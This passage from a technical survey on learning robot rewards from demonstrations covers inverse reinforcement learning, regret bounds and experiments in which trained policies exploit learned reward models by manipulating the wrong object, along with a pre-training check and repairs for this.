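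D-REX also produces data that the demonstrations lack. A noisy copy of the gripper's policy would sometimes drop the object, and those trajectories would rank low. If the encoder kept y, the head could then learn to reward holding the object.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator follows a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. Fitting the reward means minimizing log Z minus the average of R(τ) over the demonstrations, where Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Computing this sum is infeasible for large problems, so practical methods estimate it from a policy trained on the current reward. Each update raises the reward where the demonstrator went and lowers it where the policy went. For a linear head with weights w, the update to w is proportional to the demonstrations'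 average feature totals minus the policy's, so it is zero when the two match.

The maximum-entropy reward tends to be low far from the demonstrations. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an agent that has to reach the centre of a flat area, given four demonstrated paths. A useful reward would rise towards the centre from every direction, but the maximum-entropy reward was high only near the four paths. Low reward elsewhere discourages exploitation but also gives the agent little guidance from a new starting point. The paper's alternative adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it copies the demonstrator's actions, and it more than doubled the success rate of other methods in the paper's hardest generalization tests.

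Of the four fits, only maximum entropy routinely runs a policy while learning the reward, so it can correct the reward in some off-support states. Whether it does depends on the encoder. With φ = x, a policy that drops the object and drives on to the goal has the same feature totals as the demonstrations, so the update is zero and the reward for the empty gripper doesn't change.

### Rewards that explain the same demonstrations

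The fits disagree off-support because the demonstrations do not determine the reward there. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) define the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations, called the feasible reward set, as every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy earns the highest possible return from the starting states. Earlier definitions required the policy to be optimal in every state. No one can check that from recordings, which do not show what the demonstrator would do in states it never reached. They prove that this requirement is also unnecessary, because the action a feasible reward favours outside the demonstrator's support does not affect whether the demonstrator's policy is optimal.

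Even their own set cannot be learned exactly if nobody has recorded what happens after the actions the demonstrator avoided, so they bracket it between two sets that can be learned. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal whatever those actions would lead to. The super-feasible set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal for at least one possibility of what they would lead to.

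Consider three rewards for the gripper, each paid once at the end of an episode:

| Reward | Object at the goal (1, 1) | Empty gripper at the goal (1, 0) | Any other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 if held, otherwise 0: here 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The demonstrator always receives a reward of 1. Under A and B, no ending gives a higher reward, so the demonstrator is optimal whatever the unrecorded actions do, and A and B both belong to the sub-feasible set. Under C, the demonstrator is optimal only if the gripper cannot let go of the object and still reach the goal. The demonstrations never show the gripper opening, so they don't rule this out, and C belongs only to the super-feasible set. Recordings of random movement would rule out C by showing that objects fall when the gripper opens. They would not rule out B, because carrying the object still gives as much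 reward as any alternative. A and B assign different values to the state that matters, but under this definition no number of successful demonstrations can distinguish them, even with perfect knowledge of the physics.

A stronger assumption about the demonstrator can tell them apart. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) lists the feasible rewards under several such assumptions. If the demonstrator may fall short of the best return by up to t, C becomes feasible again once t reaches 1. If the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model, B becomes implausible, since a demonstrator who gained nothing by holding on should have let go some of the time. This conclusion depends on the model being accurate, and it may not be, since a person may hold on out of habit.

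Even under the maximum-entropy model, behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential, which is any bounded function Φ of the state (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). Adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step's reward does not change the demonstrator's behaviour, because the added terms cancel along a trajectory except for −Φ(s₀), which no policy can affect. Two learned rewards can therefore differ widely in individual states and still lead to the same behaviour.

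More demonstrations of the same kind reduce a different error, the one in the estimated reward weights. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that for a linear maximum-entropy reward, the square of this error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their proof does not assume that the demonstrations cover every state. But they scale the error by the curvature of the loss, so their measure leaves out any error in directions where the loss is flat.

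Rankings can rule out rewards that optimal demonstrations leave possible. Brown, Goo and Niekum calculate that each random comparison halves the remaining volume of possible weights on average, so seven would remove about 99% of it. They note that nobody can sample such comparisons in practice. Comparisons between real trajectories can also leave some weights unconstrained. For example, if the gripper holds the object throughout every ranked trajectory, and the trajectories are equally long, the rankings place no limit on the weight of y.

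An engineer can also use a fixed rule to choose between the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best action by at least a margin δ. This excludes B, because letting go of the object would have to score lower than the best action. The rule would also penalize the gripper that moves pens one at a time if every demonstrator scooped them up together.

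### New objects

The same ambiguity arises when the scene contains an object that was absent from the demonstrations. Amin and colleagues, whose robot learned to pack a paintbrush, leave the learned reward as it is and change its input. A language model compares trajectories the person preferred with others from the same scene and writes down the likely intent, such as packing art supplies. It then classifies each new object, such as modelling clay, by whether it serves that intent. The reward function treats the object as a paintbrush if it does and as a distractor if it doesn't.

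In simulations with more than 50 unseen objects, this method, GIFT, was better at predicting which of two trajectories a person would prefer than methods that matched objects by image features or by the wording of their descriptions. Its advantage over the next-best method was about 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones. Image features placed a broomstick close to a paintbrush, and text features did the same with a toothbrush. Choosing the similarity threshold using the test labels did not remove these confusions, so the problem was in the features themselves. A reward head trained on such features would be likely to give the broomstick much of the paintbrush's reward.

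These tests compare ways of matching objects, but none applies the original reward directly to the new objects. The claim that such a reward gives arbitrary values therefore rests on argument and examples. GIFT also moves the risk to the language model, which may infer intent too broadly or too narrowly. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet abstain when uncertain and that it assumes someone has already named the objects in the scene.

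### A guarantee of beating the demonstrator

Since the demonstrations leave the reward open, a guarantee about the resulting policy has to assume something about the reward's error. Brown, Goo and Niekum prove one for linear rewards. Let the learned reward be w·φ(s), with the absolute values of the weights summing to at most 1, and let the true reward be w·φ(s) + ε(s). The learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrator's average return if

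J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

Here J(π\*) is the best possible true return and J(D) is the demonstrations' average true return, so the left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimum. On the right, ε_Φ is the largest difference between the optimal and learned policies in the expected discounted total of any single feature. The last term contains ‖ε‖∞, the largest reward error in any state.

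The proof bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimal one. Part of the shortfall comes from the features, and because the weights sum to at most 1, this part cannot exceed ε_Φ. The rest comes from reward error. At worst, the estimated reward is too low by ‖ε‖∞ at every step of the optimal policy and too high by the same amount at every step of the learned one, which adds up to 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ) with discounting. If the demonstrator falls short of the optimal policy by more than the sum of these two bounds, the learned policy must be better than the demonstrator.

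Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. If the reward is never wrong by more than 0.05, the last term is 10, and even a policy with the optimal feature totals is only guaranteed to beat demonstrators who fall short of the optimal return by more than 10. If the largest error is 0.5, the last term is 100, and no demonstrator can be bad enough to satisfy the condition. The error for the empty gripper at the goal is 1, so the guarantee fails in that example, however accurate the reward is elsewhere.

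An engineer cannot tell from demonstrations alone whether the condition holds. Both returns on the left depend on the true reward, which the engineer is trying to learn, and ε_Φ depends on the features of an optimal policy that nobody has. The largest error is taken over all states, including those the demonstrations never reached. For a perfect demonstrator the left side is zero, so the condition can never hold, and many datasets of successful demonstrations come close to that case. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, which is why D-REX could succeed in eight tasks even though nobody had verified the condition.

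The dependence on the worst state is hard to avoid. Lazzati and colleagues bound the gap between the best policy and one trained on a recovered reward. Their bound can use the average reward error inside the data, but it also includes the largest reward error outside the data.

### Low training error and high regret

Engineers usually measure the average error on held-out data, because they cannot measure the largest error over all states. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low average error ensures low regret under some conditions but not others. Low regret means that the trained policy's true return is close to the best possible.

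If every state-action pair has a nonzero probability of appearing in the data, a sufficiently small average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. How small the error must be depends on the rarest pair, because a large error there barely changes the average. Successful demonstrations give many pairs zero probability, so the guarantee does not apply.

Conversely, for any fixed average error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward with that error to produce a policy with high regret. The reward can be badly wrong in a few rarely recorded states, as in the earlier example of an error confined to one step in 1,000, and a bad policy that stays in those states receives the wrong reward at every step.

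The same mismatch occurs in the gripper example, even though the fitted reward has no error on the data. A policy that drops the object at the start and moves the empty gripper to the goal earns as much fitted reward as one that carries the object there, but its true return is zero. If the gripper moves even slightly faster when empty, training will favor the policy that drops the object.

A common safeguard is to penalize the policy for departing from a reference policy, such as a clone of the demonstrator. The penalty is usually λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ. Fluri and colleagues show that even with this penalty, a reward model with low training error can produce a policy with high regret.

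Suppose the reference policy almost always succeeds but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad outcome. The learned reward is 1 for success, which is correct, and 3 for the bad outcome, whose true reward is 0. The average error on data from the reference policy is only 0.0003. The best regularized policy weights each outcome's reference probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the learned reward and λ is the regularization strength. With λ = 0.1, the bad outcome becomes about 48,500 times as likely as success.

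With λ = 1, the bad outcome would stay below 0.1%, but the same penalty would also hold back real improvements. An outcome that the reference policy reaches 1% of the time, and that is truly worth 1 more than the alternative, would rise only to 2.7%. The penalty rules out a behaviour completely only if the reference policy gives it a probability of exactly zero, which neural-network policies rarely do.

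## How policies exploit learned rewards, and a check to run before training

The gripper that drops its object and still collects full reward is an invented example. To find out whether real policies do such things, researchers have to train a policy on a learned reward and then measure its behaviour independently of that reward, for instance by reading object positions from a simulator. Few have done this with rewards learned only from successful demonstrations. The most detailed measurements come from reward models trained on far broader data.

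### Rewards learned from demonstrations alone

Szot and colleagues, whose reward rose towards the centre of a flat area, also tested whether learned rewards work from starting points that the demonstrations didn't cover. They learned each reward, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. Each reward was a neural network that took the agent's state as input, with no separately trained encoder.

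On the flat area, they compared their reward with one from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a maximum-entropy method. After 5 million training steps, the policies' average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 with their reward and 0.53 with AIRL's, though the AIRL runs varied widely. After 15 million steps, the AIRL figure had fallen to 0.08. The AIRL reward therefore peaked close to the right place, but it was almost flat away from the demonstrated paths, so the policy took longer to find the peak. This isn't reward exploitation, because the policy wasn't earning a high reward for the wrong behaviour.

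A similar gap appeared with a simulated robot arm that had to reach goals spread over a larger region than its 100 demonstrations covered. In the hardest version, policies trained on the paper's reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for AIRL and 35% for behaviour cloning, which uses no reward.

Low reward everywhere off-support also fails to distinguish dangerous unvisited states from harmless ones, as *TW-CRL* (2025) illustrates with a maze that contains traps. Three methods that learn from successful demonstrations, including AIRL, gave high rewards only to states in those demonstrations and failed to identify traps that no demonstration had entered. Successful demonstrations provide little information for telling a trap from a harmless side corridor, because they visit neither. The paper's method adds failed demonstrations, which show where the traps are.

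Other demonstration-based rewards err in the opposite direction. *SR-Reward* (2025) warns that neural networks can greatly overestimate values for unfamiliar states and actions. Its method adds artificial negative samples during training and lowers each sample's estimated reward according to its distance from the demonstrations.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, took similar precautions with a reward for robot arms. They used 30 expert demonstrations per task, a pre-trained image encoder, and five short recordings of random movement as negative examples. Their reward depends on which stage of the task the robot has reached, and it returns to the first stage when the scene looks too unfamiliar. Because the gripper takes up so little of the image that an encoder can easily miss whether it holds anything, they also trained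 a separate small network to confirm the grasp before the reward can move on to the next stage. In the gripper example, this would mean building a separate detector for y.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of what a reward model learns from successful demonstrations. They trained Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, to predict progress on 1,709 successful simulated demonstrations. On new tasks, the model's scores had a 0.96 correlation with time in successful videos, but successes ended only 0.11 higher on average than failures on a scale from 0 to 1. Also training the model to compare pairs of trajectories, still without real failures, widened the gap to 0.22. Adding 1,929 failed trajectories widened it to 0.46, and policies trained on that reward learned two simulated tasks faster.

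This test varied the reward's training data, but all three versions started with a broad encoder. It measured how quickly policies learned to succeed, but not which failures became more common during training.

### High scores for the wrong object

Later work has measured those failures, using reward models trained on many tasks. One of them, *RoboReward*, is built on Qwen3-VL, with its vision encoder frozen and its remaining layers trained to score a finished episode from 1 to 5. The 45,072 training examples came from successful demonstrations on many robots and from evaluations that included real failures.

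They created more examples of failure by keeping a successful video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on their benchmark.

The paper presents accuracy on held-out videos as a good guide to how useful a reward will be for training. In three simulated tasks, this accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the performance of the trained policies. On a real robot, training with the larger RoboReward model raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Rewards from a human judge raised success to 75% and 90%.

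Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues then tested the smaller RoboReward model on a cluttered table, where a robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack. They compared it with their own model, Robometer, which also starts from Qwen3-VL and adds small networks that use Qwen3-VL's features to predict progress and success. They trained Robometer on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. The data included failures and videos paired with the instruction for a different task.

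RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot moved an object other than the bowl. Of the 51 successes RoboReward reported during training, 45 were false, while all 18 that Robometer reported were real. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

The false scores did more damage in a second task, where the robot had to put corn in a pot and then cover the pot with its lid. The original policy often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this as a complete success, which moved the robot on to the lid. Training on RoboReward therefore reinforced the mistake. Afterward, the policy often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, the success rate reached 70%.

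The comparison has some weaknesses. Robometer's developers ran it themselves, and each success rate comes from only 20 trials. They also used RoboReward to decide when to end an episode, although it was designed to give one score at the end. Checking an unfinished episode repeatedly gives a reward model more chances to report a false success. Even so, in the bowl task the robot's success rate more than doubled although almost nine in ten of the reported successes were false, so an engineer could easily miss the errors.

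### Success and exploitation rising together

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this combination in detail, with Robometer as the main reward. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They called an execution a wrong-object failure if the robot did not open the middle drawer far enough and pulled the upper one more than 20 mm further out. The simulator supplied these labels, so they did not depend on the reward model.

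The initial policy, which had learned from demonstrations without any learned reward, succeeded in 17.2% of executions and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Fine-tuning then used Robometer's success probability at the end of each episode as the reward. A control run instead used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each training run took 5,040 episodes, and every policy was tested on the same 512 scenes.

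| Reward used for training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both outcomes. The small increase in wrong-object failures under the simulator's measure is within the margin of error. The two sets of runs shared the same task, initial policy and training method, so the difference between them must come from the reward.

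The effect carried over to a real robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran the policies on it without further training, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure. The gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards was 14.2 points (95% interval about 4 to 25).

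An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have approved the Robometer policy. Testing the reward model's overall accuracy beforehand would not have helped much either. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (1 is perfect, and 0.5 is guessing). On the initial policy's executions, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 across all failures but only 0.539 for wrong-object failures.

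The overall figure is high because most failures are easy to recognize. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress. Against the other failures, the AUROC was 0.914. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would be zero, but the overall AUROC would still be 0.76.

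Rescoring the same videos with different instructions showed what Robometer was responding to. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, scores fell almost to zero, so the model does use the type of task. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and videos of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer responded to whether a drawer had opened, but mostly not to which drawer the instruction named.

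This resembles the encoder error with the upside-down bowl but may have a different cause. The features may not encode which drawer moved, or they may encode it in a form that the head doesn't connect to the instruction. Luo and colleagues did not examine the features, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Which outcomes grow

Robometer gave wrong-object failures slightly lower scores than successes, yet training made both more common. The mathematics of the Kullback–Leibler penalty explains why.

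Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces an execution τ, and let r(τ) be the learned reward for it. Training with a penalty of strength λ looks for the distribution π that maximizes

E_π[r(τ)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀).

A small increase in π(τ) changes this objective at the rate r(τ) − λ log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) − λ. At the optimum, the rate must be the same for every execution, because otherwise moving probability from one execution to another would improve the objective. Solving for π gives

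π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/λ).

This is the weighting that made a 1-in-10,000 outcome dominate in the earlier example. To see what it does to a whole class of executions, such as wrong-object failures, write k = 1/λ for the strength of optimization and add up the probabilities of all executions with outcome c:

p_k(c) = p₀(c) × E[exp(kr) | c] / E[exp(kr)].

Both averages are over the initial policy's executions. With no optimization, k = 0 and the fraction is 1. As k starts to rise, log E[exp(kr)] grows at a rate equal to the mean reward, so log p_k(c) changes at the rate

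E[r | c] − E[r].

Under weak optimization, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the mean over all executions, even if it scores no higher than a success.

In the drawer task, the mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all executions. Successes were 0.32 above the overall mean and wrong-object failures were 0.29 above it, so the frequency of both should grow at almost the same relative rate. The other failures, which made up 69% of executions, must have averaged about 0.18 and should become less frequent.

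We can estimate the effect by assuming that every execution scores the mean for its outcome. With λ = 1, the weights are exp(0.64) = 1.90 for successes, exp(0.61) = 1.84 for wrong-object failures and exp(0.18) = 1.20 for other failures. After normalizing the weights, successes rise from 17% to 23% of executions and wrong-object failures from 14% to 18%.

Luo and colleagues saw the same shift in a second initial policy, which earlier training had already exposed to learned rewards, when they compared executions of the same scenes before and after training. Over five runs with 512 scenes each, 302 executions changed from other failures to successes, 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures, and only 45 from successes to wrong-object failures. Training had mostly replaced failures that made little progress with executions that opened a drawer, whether or not it was the right one.

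Under strong optimization, the highest individual scores matter more than the means. If wrong-object failures get the highest scores, they eventually displace successes as well. Luo and colleagues observed this in a restricted setup where the policy could learn only which of 24 fixed noise patterns to use when generating its movements. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 executions while successes fell from 12 to 4, so an engineer would at least have seen the success rate fall.

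The restricted setup also gave a more exact test of the theory. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training run, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. In the drawer runs with Robometer, the gap between the mean reward for wrong-object failures and the overall mean had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured change. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures barely predicted the growth in exploitation, with a correlation of only 0.10.

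The formula is less exact for full fine-tuning, because reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, while fine-tuning can also create new ones. For Robometer and the first initial policy, the formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. Over all eight runs, including three repetitions, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2.

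### The four-step check

Since the rule uses only executions of the initial policy, an engineer can apply it before any training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the scenes reserved for evaluation.
2. Sort the executions into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Use the reward model to score them all.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the executions they compete with.

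The check took between 120 and 512 executions in the experiments, about a tenth or less of a training run. On a real robot, a person can label the videos by hand. When Luo and colleagues scored their real-robot videos of the initial policy, wrong-object failures had an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all trials, so the check would also have flagged the reward on real images.

The fourth step requires knowing which executions compete with each other. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other execution, so the comparison is with the mean over all of them. A second task, stacking a bright red cube on a wooden block, needed a different comparison. A decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, sat next to the target. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and training could easily make it favour one position over the other, so stacking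 the decoy competed with stacking the target.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. When the near-red decoy was in that position, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.67 and stacks of the target 0.55. Under the rule, training should then favour the decoy, and wrong-object stacks did rise from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, stacks of the target averaged 0.73 and stacks of the decoy 0.52, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.

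In the second case, comparing with the mean over all executions, 0.34, would have wrongly flagged the reward. An engineer therefore has to understand how the initial policy makes its choices before relying on the check.

Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies. In the table, the comparison mean is taken over all executions for the drawer task and over stacks of the target for the stacking task. "Robometer recipe" refers to how Robometer's inventors use it for training, with a penalty for each step, a reward for progress, and an early end to the episode when the model detects success. Luo and colleagues designed the re-rendered reward as a repair.

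| Task | Reward | Wrong-object mean | Comparison mean | Predicted to grow? | Wrong-object rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first initial policy | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, first initial policy | RoboReward, larger model | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, first initial policy | Robometer recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second initial policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
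| Drawer, first initial policy | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in second position | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

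All nine predictions held, in the sense that the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than a ground-truth reward only where the check had flagged it. The rise from 14% to 16% does not count against the prediction, because training on the simulator's measure produced the same rise. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training and the other two, for Robometer with each of the drawer policies, afterwards.

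The rule held in all nine studies, which is good evidence for it, although the studies overlap a great deal. They cover two tasks and three initial policies, and eight use some version of Robometer.

### Repairing the reward

If the check flags a reward, training more gently does not solve the problem. With the second drawer policy, wrong-object failures were higher at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, up 0.7 points after 10 rounds of training and 3.8 after 40. Stopping early would have reduced the exploitation but also lost most of the gain in success.

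Another idea is to score each video with the correct instruction and again with one that names the wrong drawer, then subtract the second score from the first. This made the ranking worse because naming the wrong drawer raised the scores of successful videos and barely changed those of wrong-object failures, so successes usually ranked lower after the subtraction.

The repair that worked changes the images instead. After an execution ends, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, re-renders the video frames, and passes them to the same reward model. If the instruction was to open the middle drawer and the robot opened only the upper one, the new frames show the upper drawer in its original position and no progress on the middle one. The mean reward for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the mean over all executions, while successes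 still averaged 0.61.

Training on the re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points, about as much as training on the simulator's own measure did. In the stacking case where Robometer had favoured the decoy, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the policy never stacked the wrong object. On the real robot, policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward. Their success rates were about the same.

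In one control, drawing the frames again without moving the objects back did not stop the exploitation, so the improvement comes from resetting the objects. A second control used a simpler rule that gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. Training on this rule cut the number of successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had also moved another drawer by more than 1 mm.

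The repair needs no outcome labels, but it does need a simulator that can move objects and redraw the scene, and a way to identify the objects the instruction names. It addresses only the reward a policy earns by moving the wrong object. In the gripper example, the robot leaves the right object behind. Resetting everything else would not change the image, and an encoder that ignores y would still give the empty gripper full reward.

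### What these experiments leave open

The check is similarly limited, because it compares only kinds of failure that someone has already defined and scores only behaviour that the initial policy already shows. That policy opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its executions, so 512 executions provided 72 examples. If a policy drops its object once in 10,000 attempts, the check will probably miss it, even though strong optimization could make that outcome common. In the stacking task, half of the 48 demonstrations the policy had learned from already showed the wrong behaviour, with the robot stacking the decoy.

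These experiments also don't show whether a narrow encoder, trained only on successful demonstrations, would be exploited more or in other ways. Robometer and RoboReward both learned from many robots and scenes, with failures and mismatched instructions in the data, and policies still exploited them, so broad data alone does not prevent exploitation. Luo and colleagues suggest adding harder negative examples, in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

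None of the studies described so far answers that question. Answering it would require training one encoder on successful demonstrations and another on broad data, fitting the same kind of reward head to the same demonstrations, training policies in the same way, and counting each kind of failure independently of the reward. Zakka and colleagues came close when they compared their demonstration-trained encoder with a network trained on photographs, but they measured how quickly policies learned the task, not how those policies exploited the reward. Brown and colleagues varied only the encoder's training objective in their Atari games, and trained every encoder on the same ranked play. A low game score in their study could mean either that the policy exploited its reward or that it failed to learn.

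## Penalizing unfamiliar states with density ratios

Unlike the four-step check, a penalty on unfamiliar states doesn't require a list of known failures. It lowers the reward in states that the policy visits much more often than the demonstrator did, because the demonstrations provide little evidence about the reward there. The penalty requires the density ratio ρ(s) = d_E(s)/d_π(s), where d_E is the demonstrations' occupancy and d_π is the policy's. A ratio of 4 means that the state is four times as common in the demonstrations as under the policy, while a ratio near 0 means that the policy visits it far more often than the demonstrator did.

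### Reading the ratio from a classifier

Estimating the density of camera images is very hard, but a classifier can estimate the ratio of two densities without estimating either one. An engineer takes equal numbers of states from the demonstrations and the policy, and trains a discriminator D(s) to output the probability that s came from the demonstrations. Training maximizes

E_{s∼d_E}[log D(s)] + E_{s∼d_π}[log(1 − D(s))].

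A single state contributes d_E(s) log D(s) + d_π(s) log(1 − D(s)) to this sum. Setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero gives d_E(s)/D(s) = d_π(s)/(1 − D(s)), so at the optimum

D(s) = d_E(s) / (d_E(s) + d_π(s)) and D(s)/(1 − D(s)) = d_E(s)/d_π(s) = ρ(s).

Suppose a state makes up 2% of the demonstration frames and 0.5% of the policy's. With equal numbers of frames from each, the best discriminator outputs D = 0.02/0.025 = 0.8, so D/(1 − D) is 4, the true ratio. With ten times as many policy frames as demonstration frames, the same state would get D = 0.29 and D/(1 − D) = 0.4. The derivation in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) corrects for this by multiplying D/(1 − D) by the number of policy samples divided by the number of demonstration samples, which here gives 0.4 × 10 = 4.

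These formulas describe a discriminator with unlimited data and flexibility. A real discriminator is least reliable where the ratio is extreme, because one of the two samples has few or no examples there.

### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, uses the discriminator as the whole reward. The policy receives more reward when its states look like the demonstrator's, and training alternates between updating the policy and retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest states. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, stress that GAIL learns a measure of similarity to use as the reward, rather than trying to recover the reward behind the demonstrator's behaviour.

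GAIL's usual reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive. A common alternative, log D, is always negative. Their sum is log D − log(1 − D), the logarithm of the density ratio, which can have either sign. If failing ends the episode, a policy trained on the negative reward may learn to fail early, and one trained on the positive reward may learn only to avoid failing. Despite this risk, Blondé and colleagues got much better results with the positive form than with the sum on simulated walking and balancing tasks.

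The log ratio is the easiest form to interpret. Its average over the policy's own states is −KL(d_π ‖ d_E), the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two occupancies, so a policy that maximizes it copies how often the demonstrator visited each state. If the policy matches the demonstrator's occupancy exactly, ρ is 1 and the reward is the same in every state. The final discriminator is then useless for training a new policy, unlike the reward models in earlier sections, which an engineer can freeze and reuse.

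### Adding a ratio to a progress reward

*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia et al., 2024) kept a reusable progress reward and used the density ratio only as a penalty. Its ranking model gives each frame s a score u(s), fitted to expert videos with the Bradley–Terry model so that later frames score higher. If the first frame scores zero, the estimated probability that s is further along than the start is p(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−u(s))). The progress reward is log p(s), and learning it requires no recorded actions or policy.

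To see how this reward extrapolates, they trained it on 20 demonstrations of a route through a maze with two walls. The reward rose along the route as intended, but it was also high in parts of the maze that no demonstration had entered, so moving greedily towards higher reward would not necessarily lead to the goal.

They therefore subtracted a penalty for leaving the demonstrations' occupancy. The policy now maximizes

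E_{s∼d_π}[log p(s)] − α KL(d_π ‖ d_E),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is itself an average over the policy's states, KL(d_π ‖ d_E) = E_{s∼d_π}[log(d_π(s)/d_E(s))], so the two terms combine into a reward for each state:

r(s) = log p(s) + α log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)) = log p(s) + α log(D(s)/(1 − D(s))).

The penalty in earlier sections compares the policy with a reference policy. The density-ratio penalty instead compares it with the demonstrations and requires only their states.

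With α = 1, the penalty for an unfamiliar state can far outweigh the gain from reaching the goal. By construction p is 0.5 at the first frame and cannot exceed 1, so going from the start to the goal raises log p by at most 0.69, while a state where D = 0.01 loses 4.6. If the policy could achieve any occupancy, the best one would be proportional to d_E(s) p(s)^(1/α), by the same calculation as for the reference policy. With α = 1, a wrongly ranked state's occupancy relative to d_E could then be at most twice that of the demonstrations' first frames. With α = 0.1 the factor is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, so a weak penalty would still let the policy move into rare states with spuriously high values.

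All of this assumes an accurate discriminator. In the maze, the discriminator at first favoured the right-hand half, whether or not a demonstration had gone there. It learned to separate the demonstrated route from the rest only as the policy explored, and the combined reward was then high in the correct places.

On a real robot arm, Yang, Tjia and colleagues compared their method with GAIL. Lower is better in every row.

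| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from goal (cm) | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Pushing | Final distance from goal (cm) | 0 | 1.26 |
| Pushing around an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
| Opening a drawer | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
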